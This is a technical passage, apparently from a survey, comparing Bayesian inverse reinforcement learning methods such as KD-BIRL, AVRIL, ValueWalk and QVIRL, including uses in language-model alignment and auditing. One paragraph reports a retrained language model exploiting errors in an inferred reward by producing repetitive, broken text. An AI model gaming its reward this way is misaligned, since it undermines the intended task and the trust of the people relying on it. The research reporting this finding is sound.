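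Some of the remaining uncertainty was still useful. In Beam Rider, a player that never presses a button survives for almost 100,000 steps and scores nothing. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 predicted for a player that scored 2,587. But in the worst 5% of the posterior, the idle player's return was −1,557 or lower, compared with 31.5 or lower for the scoring player, so a performance bound would have revealed the problem. In Seaquest, the idle player looked good by both measures until Brown and colleagues added a ranked example of its play.

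### Experts whose rewards are known

Sometimes an observer has records of other experts whose goals are already known. For example, a hospital may record what each doctor was trying to achieve, and the observer wants to infer the goals of a new doctor with few patients. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses kernel density estimation to estimate the likelihood from such records.

Each training record j contains a state s_j, an action a_j and the reward function R_j of the expert who took it. The estimated likelihood of seeing action a in state s under a candidate reward R is

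p(s,a | R) = Σ_j K_j K'_j / Σ_j K'_j

K_j measures how close (s,a) is to record j's state and action, and K'_j measures how close R is to R_j. The formula therefore measures how often experts with rewards similar to R took similar actions in similar states. The sampler needs no Q-values because the training experts have in effect already done the planning.

In the two-destination problem, say 88 of 100 known experts with rewards (1,0) chose A, as did 12 of 100 with rewards (0,1). For the candidate (0.7, 0.3), which is closer to the first group, a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 gives the two groups weights of 0.70 and 0.14. The estimated probability of A is then 0.75, while the Boltzmann formula with β = 2 gives 0.69. For the candidate (3,0), far from any known expert, the formula gives 0.998, but the estimate is only 0.88, the rate in the nearest group, because the estimated likelihood levels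 off outside the range of the training rewards.

Mandyam and colleagues proved that with unlimited training records and demonstrations, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires the training rewards to cover the whole space of possible rewards, and it does not establish how quickly the posterior concentrates. The training experts must also have worked in a similar environment, because the formula estimates how often experts visit a state as well as what they do there.

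A reward space with many dimensions is hard to cover. On a 2 × 2 grid, with two known rewards for training, the posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than those of the 2007 method and AVRIL, a variational method by Chan and van der Schaar. On a 5 × 5 grid with a separate reward for each cell, the posterior mean put the highest reward in the right cell but gave incorrect values for some of the others. For a 10 × 10 grid, Mandyam and colleagues reduced the reward to two weights, one for each coordinate, and recovered their signs and relative sizes.

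The largest test of KD-BIRL simulated treating patients with sepsis. A neural network compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features, and the training data came from four known rewards. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated actions from the new doctor, KD-BIRL's rewards generally lost less value than AVRIL's. Giving AVRIL a prior based on the training rewards did not consistently close the gap. These tests measured lost value and how concentrated the posterior was around the true reward. They did not check calibration, and a narrow posterior can understate the uncertainty.

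The time per evaluation now grows with the number of training records multiplied by the number of demonstrations, instead of with the number of states. Mandyam and colleagues expect worse estimates if the training experts did not act optimally for the rewards attributed to them.

### What the speed costs

All of these methods gain speed by using extra data, a smaller reward space or more hardware, and several use more than one of these. Bayesian REX needs both rankings and a fixed set of features, and Michini's largest grids required both subgoals and 25 processor cores. None of the methods helps much when an observer has only one expert's unranked actions and wants a full posterior over a separate reward for every state.

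## Variational approximation without repeated planning

In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar introduced Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). It works from an expert's recorded actions alone, without rankings, other experts with known rewards or a model of the environment. It trains two neural networks together once, instead of planning for thousands of candidate rewards. It combines variational inference, a general statistical technique, with a second approximation that is specific to IRL and causes most of AVRIL's problems.

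### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a family of simple distributions q(R), such as Gaussians, and looks for the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL( q ‖ P(R|D) ) = E_q[ log q(R) − log P(R|D) ]

E_q means the average over rewards drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The observer cannot compute it directly, because P(R|D) contains P(D), which is an average over every possible reward. Substituting Bayes' rule separates out the difficult part:

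KL( q ‖ P(R|D) ) = log P(D) − { E_q[ log P(D|R) ] − KL( q ‖ P(R) ) }

P(D) is the same for every q, so minimising the divergence means maximising the expression in braces. This expression is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because P(D) is called the evidence and the ELBO never exceeds log P(D). As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference*, the first term favours distributions over rewards that explain the data, and the second favours distributions close to the prior.

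The table shows how the terms trade off in the two-destination example, with four equally likely candidates and one observed a. Here log P(D) is −0.519.

| Distribution q | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on (1,0) | −0.127 | 1.386 | −1.513 |
| Half on (1,0), half on (2,1) | −0.127 | 0.693 | −0.820 |
| The prior | −0.768 | 0 | −0.768 |
| The exact posterior | −0.346 | 0.173 | −0.519 |

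The point estimate (1,0) explains the action as well as any candidate, but it has the lowest ELBO because it excludes three others that are still possible.

Blei and colleagues say variational inference is usually faster than MCMC and easier to apply to large data sets, because the optimiser can work on small batches. But MCMC samples approach the exact posterior if the walk runs long enough, whereas variational inference can only find the closest member of the chosen family. Variational inference also generally underestimates the posterior's variance, because the KL divergence is an average over q. It heavily penalises a q that includes rewards with almost no posterior probability, but hardly penalises one that omits rewards that are probable under the posterior.

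A mean-field approximation, which treats the unknowns as independent, can greatly understate uncertainty. Suppose that r_A and r_B have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1, the expert's β is 2, and the true difference r_A − r_B is 1. After about 240 observed choices, the observer knows the difference to within about 0.1 but still does not know the overall level of the rewards. Each reward has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in the exact posterior, but 0.10 in the best mean-field Gaussian, because wider independent distributions would include many pairs with the wrong difference.

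Variational inference alone still requires Q-values for each reward drawn from q, and the optimiser also needs the gradients of those Q-values with respect to the reward. Chan and van der Schaar point out that if the Q-values are learned by a neural network, computing these gradients requires differentiating through the network's entire training run, which is impractical.

### One Q-function for all the rewards

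AVRIL's first network takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution q_φ over the reward for that input. The second network returns a Q-value Q_θ(s,a) for each action. Chan and van der Schaar put these Q-values directly into the Boltzmann likelihood, so no planning is necessary.

This substitution alone would disconnect the reward from the expert's behaviour. The likelihood would depend only on the second network, and the first would maximise the ELBO by returning the prior. To reconnect them, Chan and van der Schaar rearrange the Bellman equation to compute the reward that the Q-values imply:

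R(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a')

Here s' and a' are the next state and action in the demonstration. In the mouse's corridor, stepping right from the middle cell has a Q-value of 9 and staying with the cheese has a Q-value of 10. The implied reward in the middle cell is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and with the cheese it is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. This calculation takes one subtraction per step, whereas computing the Q-values from the rewards took 66 sweeps of value iteration.

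Chan and van der Schaar require the implied reward to be reasonably probable under q_φ. They turn this constraint into a penalty of strength λ, which gives the objective that both networks maximise:

Σ_(s,a,s',a')∈D [ log( exp(βQ_θ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s,b)) ) − KL( q_φ(R(s,a)) ‖ P(R(s,a)) ) + λ log q_φ( Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a') ) ]

Every term uses only recorded steps, so the observer needs neither transition probabilities nor a simulator. The method differs slightly from the 2007 likelihood because it uses the expert's next action instead of the best one. Q_θ therefore reflects the reward the expert loses through later mistakes.

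The first term on its own is behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. Such a classifier can add any constant to its scores for a state without changing its predictions. The other two terms remove this freedom by treating the scores as Q-values. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term for one step is

½( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

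If μ matches the implied reward, this term penalises the square of that reward. AVRIL therefore learns its policy by behavioural cloning with a preference for small implied rewards.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call training one policy alongside a distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect". A Q-function belongs to a single reward, so it cannot reflect the whole distribution. They hoped instead to learn a policy that reflects the expected reward. The 2007 theorem partly supports this aim, since planning for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. But the ELBO contains an average of log-likelihoods, which differs from the log-likelihood under the average reward.

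For example, if q gives rewards (1,0) and (0,1) equal probability, the average log-likelihood of action a is −1.13, whereas its log-likelihood under the mean reward, (0.5, 0.5), is −0.69. In the true ELBO, the demonstrations narrow the posterior because a distribution that is too wide includes rewards under which the demonstrated actions are unlikely, and this lowers the expected log-likelihood. AVRIL's likelihood term does not contain q_φ, so the demonstrations cannot narrow q_φ in this way.

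### The experiments of 2021

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL mainly for medicine, where researchers can't try out a half-trained policy on patients. They tested it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, using daily measurements of patients' conditions and the treatments their doctors chose. In one task, the policy predicted whether a patient would be on a ventilator. In the other, it also predicted whether the patient would receive antibiotics, which made four possible actions.

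In both tasks, AVRIL predicted held-out decisions with higher accuracy and average precision than every other method compared, including behavioural cloning and several more elaborate methods that also learn without access to the environment. Chan and van der Schaar left out earlier Bayesian methods because repeated planning made them impractical. They also trained a new policy on AVRIL's inferred reward, and it did nearly as well as AVRIL's own policy.

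The inferred rewards were medically plausible. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average. When Chan and van der Schaar restricted the reward to a weighted sum of measurements, blood pressure had the largest influence. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so these results could not show whether the posterior was accurate.

AVRIL was also tested on three standard simulated tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, in Acrobot it swings a jointed arm above a certain height, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. AVRIL received between one and 15 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept in CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth in LunarLander. It matched the demonstrator's performance in all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than methods designed only for imitation.

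Chan and van der Schaar could compare the posterior with a known reward only in a small gridworld. There, the posterior standard deviation was high in states the expert rarely or never visited and low elsewhere, which they interpreted as the correct response to missing evidence. They made the comparison by eye and did not measure how often the true reward fell within the posterior's credible intervals.

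### What determines the width of the posterior

The objective itself reveals how AVRIL sets the variance. Suppose that μ exactly matches the implied reward for some step. The terms that contain σ² then add up to

½(1 − λ) log σ² − ½σ²

which is highest when σ² = 1 − λ. With λ = 0 the standard deviation is 1, the same as in the prior. It is 0.71 with λ = 0.5 and 0.10 with λ = 0.99. If λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks towards zero and only a point estimate is left.

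The formula does not include the expert's choices or the number of demonstrations. Observing the same step 1,000 times multiplies both the KL term and the penalty by 1,000, so the best σ² stays the same. If random transitions make the implied reward vary between visits, a large λ makes σ² follow that variation, which is not uncertainty about the reward either.

The gridworld result is weak evidence for the same reason. With λ = 0.5, visited states would have a standard deviation of 0.71, and unvisited states would keep the prior value of 1 if the KL term covers them. The map would look right even if the expert's actions carried almost no information about the reward.

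In the two-destination problem with 240 observed choices, λ = 0.5 happens to give each reward the correct standard deviation of 0.71. But AVRIL returns a separate mean and variance for each reward and no covariance, so the difference r_A − r_B would have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. Setting λ to 0.99 would bring the standard deviation of the difference close to 0.1, but would make those of the individual rewards far too small.

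Bajgar and colleagues attribute the lack of variance to AVRIL's use of a single Q-function. With known transitions, each optimal Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so if λ enforces the Bellman equation strictly, q_φ must put all its probability on that reward. The true posterior includes rewards with different Q-functions, some of which have different optimal policies. For example, after one observation of a, the posterior still gives a probability of 0.05 to (0,1), under which B is the better destination. AVRIL can represent this kind of disagreement only by allowing some violation of the Bellman equation.

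Bajgar and colleagues (2024) wrote that learning a point estimate of the Q-function meant "sacrificing Bayesianism". They later measured AVRIL's posterior and found it overconfident. They also note that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing λ. Choosing the λ that gives the best predictions of held-out actions would not ensure a realistic variance, because those predictions come from Q_θ and do not depend directly on σ².

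AVRIL's posterior is also difficult to use in methods that need a posterior over rewards. ActiveVaR, for instance, compares the apprentice's policy with the optimal policy for each sampled reward. AVRIL has only one set of Q-values, so the observer would have to sample rewards and plan for each of them, which brings back the computation that AVRIL avoids.

Bajgar and colleagues also criticise the restriction to recorded steps. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can infer something about places the expert avoided. For example, a nearby treasure that the expert ignored is probably worth little. The ability to make such inferences is one of the main advantages of IRL over behavioural cloning, and the 2021 version of AVRIL largely loses it. However, a hospital without a simulator may have little choice, and the experiments suggest that AVRIL works well if the hospital only wants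 to predict treatments.

### Language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown. Exact planning is still impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of 20 tokens.

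*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies AVRIL to language models. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds two outputs to a pretrained language model. One gives the Q-value of every possible next token. The other gives the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian reward at each position in the text, whereas standard reward models score only the complete response.

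One version of AVA learns from good responses alone. Another learns from pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and it lowers the probability p of the rejected response. Its ELBO contains log(1 − p), but the training objective uses −log p instead. When p is one in a million, log(1 − p) is practically zero and barely changes as p falls further, while −log p still grows by 2.3 with every tenfold reduction in p. Because −log p is not the logarithm of a probability, the training no longer approximates a posterior for the stated model. Cai and colleagues also add a term that directly increases the gap between the mean rewards of the two responses.

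The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three reward models gave the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard choice, and Preference Transformer also gives rewards to intermediate steps. Training started from two small language models, GPT-2 and BART.

| Data | Starting model | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
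| Harmlessness | GPT-2 | 70.02 | 70.26 | 70.27 |
| Harmlessness | BART | 68.96 | 71.32 | 72.30 |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 | 69.39 | 71.37 | 72.37 |
| Helpfulness | BART | 67.56 | 72.37 | 74.84 |
| Summaries | GPT-2 | 59.27 | 59.31 | 61.79 |
| Summaries | BART | 59.27 | 56.91 | 64.31 |

Removing the KL term and the Bellman penalty, which AVRIL adds to imitation, reduced AVA's accuracy in all six cases, by 0.8 to 9.5 percentage points. These terms therefore seem to help. The benefit was smaller when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to fine-tune Llama-2-7b. On helpfulness, its responses beat those from Bradley–Terry training in 1.8% of comparisons, lost in 1.0% and tied in the rest. Fine-tuning used only the mean rewards, and none of these tests checked the standard deviations.

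*X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) used AVRIL for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher replaces the expert, and the reward distribution encourages the student to act consistently with whatever reward the teacher learned from. With a student of 77 million parameters, X-KD scored 13.81 on summaries and 26.73 on translation, compared with 13.62 and 26.61 for an established distillation method. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 12.35% with both methods.

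Cai and Yuan point out that the ELBO calls for a likelihood that depends on the reward, but AVRIL's does not, and the Bellman penalty compensates for this only indirectly. They also acknowledge that the results are sensitive to λ. Their method outputs the student model and uses the approximate posterior only to guide training.

A simpler way to avoid planning is to treat a language model's whole response as one action. Nothing follows it, so its Q-value equals its reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *The Alignment Auditor* to infer what training has taught a model to pursue. They compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the model before further training and one from after it. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula that Bayesian REX uses for rankings. They approximate the posterior over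 the weights with a mean-field Gaussian. Unlike AVRIL, the method maximises a true ELBO, because each sampled set of weights gives the likelihood directly.

In the main test, the further training had used a toxicity classifier as its reward, so the true reward was known. The inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text, and did so better for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a one-billion-parameter model. Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model using the posterior mean as the reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier. When they used a posterior inferred from only the first fifth of the data, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward by producing repetitive and broken text.

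These results support the posterior mean more than the uncertainty around it. Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. They suggest that an expanding posterior would reveal conflicting data. But in their model, the best variance σ_j² for weight j after each round satisfies

1/σ_j² = 1/s_j² + α² Σ_i Δ_ij² E_q[ p_i(1 − p_i) ]

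Here s_j² is the variance before the round, α is a fixed scale, Δ_ij is the difference in feature j between the two responses in pair i, and p_i is the predicted probability of the expert's response. The sum cannot be negative, so an exact optimiser would never widen the posterior, whatever the data. Randomly swapping the two responses in each pair would generally narrow it faster, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5.

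Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a response's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance. For a response with standardised features φ_j, the variance is Σ_j σ_j²φ_j², a weighted squared distance from the average training text. The variance can flag unusual text, but it would do so even if the inferred preferences were wrong. The predicted preferences were well calibrated, but this does not test calibration over rewards, since different rewards can predict the same preferences.

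Other recent work on language models uses only part of Bayesian IRL. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) infers how much an agent values each state from its choices between neighbouring states. It uses a Boltzmann likelihood but fits a single set of weights rather than a posterior. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) starts from a posterior over reward functions for reasoning steps and approximates it with a weighted ensemble of reward models. But it trains those models on supervised data rather than inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour.

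## Inference over values instead of rewards

AVRIL computes rewards by subtracting Q-values, but it has only one set of Q-values, so it cannot represent rewards that would imply different ones. Two later methods keep the subtraction but use a distribution over Q-values. ValueWalk (2024) samples from that distribution, and QVIRL (August 2026) approximates it with a Gaussian.

### One subtraction instead of a planning run

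Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward for an action:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max_a' Q(s',a') ]

In the two-destination example, where γ is 0.5, suppose the Q-value of staying in A is 2. The reward there is then r_A = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Computing the Q-value from the reward instead requires summing the infinite series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ….

Doing the subtraction for every state takes about as much work as a single sweep of value iteration. On the grid of 10,000 cells considered earlier, that is 200,000 operations instead of the 20 million in a planning run. The reward for an action depends only on its Q-value and the Q-values in the states it might lead to, so an observer can also compute rewards for only a few states.

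Inferring Q-values instead of rewards loses no information, because every reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function and the formula gives exactly one reward for every Q-function. A distribution over either therefore determines a distribution over the other. This works only if the reward and the Q-function have the same number of unknowns. If the reward depends only on the state, freely chosen Q-values will usually imply different rewards for different actions in the same state. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by inferring one value per state, V(s), and subtracting the discounted value of the best next step to get the reward.

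### IQ-Learn and the limits of the inversion

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the same inversion to find a point estimate. They started from a version of maximum-entropy IRL with two nested problems. An outer loop looks for a reward that makes the expert look better than any other policy, and an inner loop finds the best competing policy for each reward. Both can be written in terms of soft Q-values, which determine the best policy and imply the reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V is the soft state value. A single maximisation remains:

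J(Q) = E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s₀) ]

The first term favours high implied rewards along the expert's path. The second subtracts the value the best policy could obtain from the starting state s₀. Typically, φ(x) = x − x²/4α, which discourages large rewards.

Given one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn matched or came close to the expert on five simulated robot tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while a leading adversarial method scored 233. With 20 demonstrations, it reached the expert's level in the Atari game Space Invaders. On one of the robot tasks, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. However, Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and do not transfer easily.

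The inversion cannot resolve the ambiguity in the behaviour itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, without the penalty on large rewards, adding an arbitrary number c(s) to every Q-value in state s leaves IQ-Learn's objective unchanged but shifts the implied rewards by the shaping term c(s) − γE[c(s')].

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) gives an extreme case. If an expert follows the soft model, then using the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, log π(a|s), as the reward explains the behaviour perfectly. If the expert in the two-destination problem chooses A 88.1% of the time, this reward is −0.127 for going to A, −2.127 for going to B and 0 for being in either place. It ranks policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted, but would be useless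 if the routes changed.

To pick out one reward, van der Laan and colleagues require the user to constrain the reward in each state, for example by fixing the reward for doing nothing. They then estimate the expert's policy, compute a Q-function from it and subtract to get the reward. Economists have used such constraints since the 1980s to infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. A Bayesian method instead uses a prior over rewards and keeps all the rewards that fit.

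### ValueWalk and the change of variables

ValueWalk is an MCMC method that walks through value functions instead of rewards. For a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, Bajgar and colleagues evaluate each proposal as follows:

1. Find the best action in each state according to the proposed values.
2. Subtract to get the reward that the values imply.
3. Compute the prior density of that reward, with a correction for the change of variables.
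4. Compute the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations directly from the proposed values.
5. Multiply the two and use the result in the acceptance rule.

In the mouse's corridor, state values of 9, 9 and 10 imply rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. If the walk proposes raising the first value to 10, the implied reward in the left cell becomes 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. PolicyWalk had to rerun policy iteration for this change, while ValueWalk computes the new rewards with three subtractions.

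The correction in step 3 is necessary because a probability density measures probability per unit of volume, and going from rewards to values stretches the space. Suppose r_A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives it a density of 1. The Q-value of staying in A is twice as large, so the same probability covers the range from 0 to 2 and the density is only ½. In general,

p_Q(Q) = p_R( (I − γP̄)Q ) · det(I − γP̄)

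where P̄ contains the probability of going from each state-action pair to each other pair if the agent takes the best action next. The determinant is the factor by which the density changes. For staying in A, it is 1 − 0.5 = ½.

The determinant depends on the best policy, so it doesn't always cancel in the acceptance rule. In the corridor it is 0.1 for rewards under which the mouse should always go right, and 0.01 for rewards under which a mouse in the left cell should stay there. Without the determinant, the walk would give the second kind ten times too much weight relative to the first. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. That is plausible when the demonstrations leave little doubt about the best policy, but leaving it out would be risky when the best policy is uncertain. Computing a determinant takes time proportional to the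 cube of the matrix's size, though the sampler can reuse the result until the best policy changes.

Bajgar and colleagues also proved that if the walk over Q-values satisfies the usual balance condition, the implied walk over rewards does too. Given enough time, the sampled rewards therefore come from the true posterior. The method can also handle unknown transition probabilities by sampling them together with the Q-values.

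### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Every step of this calculation is differentiable if a smooth weighted average that favours the best actions replaces the maximum. The gradient of the posterior density gives the direction in which to change all the values at once to make them more probable. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method physicists introduced in 1987, uses this gradient to make long moves.

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the sampler to a frictionless puck sliding over a landscape. The height at each point is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable values lie in valleys. The sampler gives the puck a random push, follows its path for a while and proposes the point where it ends up. A computer has to approximate the path in short steps of length ε. Each step updates the momentum p and the position q using the slope U'(q):

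p ← p − (ε/2) U'(q), then q ← q + εp, then p ← p − (ε/2) U'(q)

For a standard Gaussian, U(q) = q²/2 and the slope is q. A puck that starts at q = 0 with momentum 1 and takes five steps of 0.3 reaches q = 1.01, about one standard deviation away. On an exact path, the total energy, q²/2 + p²/2, would stay at 0.5. The five approximate steps raise it to about 0.51, so the sampler accepts the move with probability e^−0.01, or about 99%.

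HMC's advantage over a random walk grows with the number of unknowns. For an idealised distribution of d independent variables, Neal estimates that the time per nearly independent sample grows as d² for a random walk and as d^(5/4) for HMC. Going from 9 variables to 144 therefore multiplies the time by 256 for a random walk and by 32 for HMC.

The user still has to choose the number of steps. Too few make HMC behave like a random walk, and too many waste computation. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, removed the need to choose by extending each path until it starts to turn back on itself. ValueWalk uses this version of HMC.

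HMC can also sample rewards directly. As long as the best policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and the gradient is easy to compute. But the sampler has to find the best policy again at each short step along a path, so each proposal may require many planning runs. Bajgar and colleagues built this version, PolicyWalk-HMC, to separate the benefit of HMC from the benefit of working with values.

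### How much faster it is

The table gives the seconds per effective sample, which is the total time divided by the number of independent samples that would give estimates as precise as the correlated samples do.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13, and the switch from rewards to values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. Drawing 100 independent samples would take 77 seconds with ValueWalk and almost seven hours with PolicyWalk.

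ValueWalk's running time barely changed between 36 and 144 states, probably because most of it was fixed overhead. A grid of 144 cells is still small, and the time would have to grow eventually on larger ones. On the 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues compared the samples from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk state by state and found no significant differences, so ValueWalk's speed did not come from sampling a different distribution.

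On the same grid, a sampler can find features of the posterior that a Gaussian approximation would miss. The expert started in one corner and walked to a goal with reward 10, avoiding an obstacle with reward −30. Under the posterior, the goal's reward could be positive or slightly negative, because the goal ended the episode and the expert might have gone there to escape unpleasant cells. It could be negative only if the other rewards were negative too. Nearly all the posterior probability was on rewards under which the obstacle was worse than the two cells below it. Several rewards had strongly skewed distributions, and some pairs were tightly correlated.

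AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge on this grid. Its reward distributions were much narrower, and they gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the obstacle and the goal. The expert never entered the obstacle, so AVRIL did not give it a lower reward than most other cells until Bajgar and colleagues added knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

### ValueWalk in continuous environments

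When there are too many states to sample a separate value for each, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that outputs Q-values. At a chosen set of states and actions, it computes rewards by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q-value, then evaluates a Gaussian-process prior on those rewards. It again computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values. ValueWalk is the first MCMC method for Bayesian IRL in continuous state spaces.

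This version is less exact than the finite one. Its formula for the posterior omits the determinant, and many different weights can give the same Q-function, so the proof for finite problems does not apply. Without a model of the environment, it must also replace the average over next states with the single next state recorded in the data.

That replacement can distort the prior when transitions are random. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9 its Q-value is 4.5, so a single recorded transition implies a reward of either −4.5 or 4.5. These average to the true reward of 0, but a Gaussian prior penalises their squares, which do not cancel. The inference is therefore biased towards Q-functions whose values vary little between possible next states.

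Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, the tasks used in AVRIL's 2021 experiments, which have almost deterministic transitions. ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and another imitation method. With more demonstrations, its predictions of held-out actions became more accurate and more confident, while AVRIL's often became less confident. With few demonstrations of LunarLander, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average log-probability of −10, or about 1 in 20,000, although only four actions were available.

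ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues also used tiny networks, with one layer of eight units for CartPole and two layers of 24 units for LunarLander. The LunarLander network has about 900 weights with one output per action, while a standard network for Atari games has more than a million. HMC reduces the computation needed to explore many dimensions, but it still has to explore all of them.

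### QVIRL: a Gaussian distribution over Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026, replaces the walk with variational inference. It represents the posterior over Q-values as a multivariate Gaussian in small environments and as a Gaussian process in continuous ones. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs three things: the mean of the Q-value, its standard deviation σ, and a short list of numbers e called an embedding. The covariance between two Q-values is

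Cov( Q(s,a), Q(s',a') ) = σ(s,a) σ(s',a') k(e,e')

where the kernel k is close to 1 for similar embeddings.

These covariances, which AVRIL lacks, matter for two reasons. First, an expert's choices reveal only differences between Q-values, so after 240 observed choices in the two-destination problem, the two rewards should have a correlation of 0.99.

Covariances also determine how uncertain the reward is after the subtraction. If V' is the value of the next state, then

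Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q,V') + γ² Var(V')

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Q and V' both have a standard deviation of 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1.35 if Q and V' are independent, but only 0.32 if their correlation is 0.95.

The subtraction includes a maximum over the next actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables. If their means are μ₁ and μ₂ and their difference has standard deviation ω, the mean of the larger is

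μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), where ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. If both Q-values have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and are independent, the larger has mean 1.56 and standard deviation 0.83. With more than two actions, QVIRL treats this result as a Gaussian, compares it with the third action, and so on. The reward is then Gaussian too.

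A simpler option is to use the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example, that would put the next state's value at 1 instead of 1.56 and, with γ = 0.9, overestimate the reward by 0.51. The error disappears when one action is clearly the best. Bajgar and colleagues found that this option worked well in most cases and recommend starting with it when reimplementing the method.

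### The likelihood and the training objective

To find the probability of an observed action, QVIRL has to average the Boltzmann formula over all the Q-values in its Gaussian. This average has no exact formula. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, derived an approximation for use in image classifiers. QVIRL adapts it as

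P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a' exp( −β(μ_a − μ_a') / √(1 + 3β²v_aa'/π²) )

where μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v_aa' is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and a'. Suppose β is 2 and action a is better than b by 1. If the difference is certain, the probability of a is 0.88. If it has a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls to 0.79.

The formula is exact when there is no uncertainty, but Lu and colleagues did not measure its error in other cases. With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1, so Lu and colleagues rescale them. QVIRL's published formula omits this step. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages of 10,000 random samples for two actions and found it reasonably accurate, though less so as the correlation between the Q-values decreased.

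Training minimises

−Σ_(s,a)∈D log P(a|s) + KL( q(R) ‖ P(R) )

where q(R) is the reward distribution that the Q-values imply. In a small environment the KL term covers every state and action, so knowledge of the dynamics affects the inferred rewards even in places the expert never visited.

Bajgar and colleagues describe this objective as similar to the ELBO, but the two can leave different amounts of uncertainty. The ELBO averages the log-likelihood over possible rewards, whereas QVIRL averages the likelihood of each action and then takes the logarithm. QVIRL's likelihood term therefore does not penalise a wide distribution if its average prediction matches the expert's behaviour.

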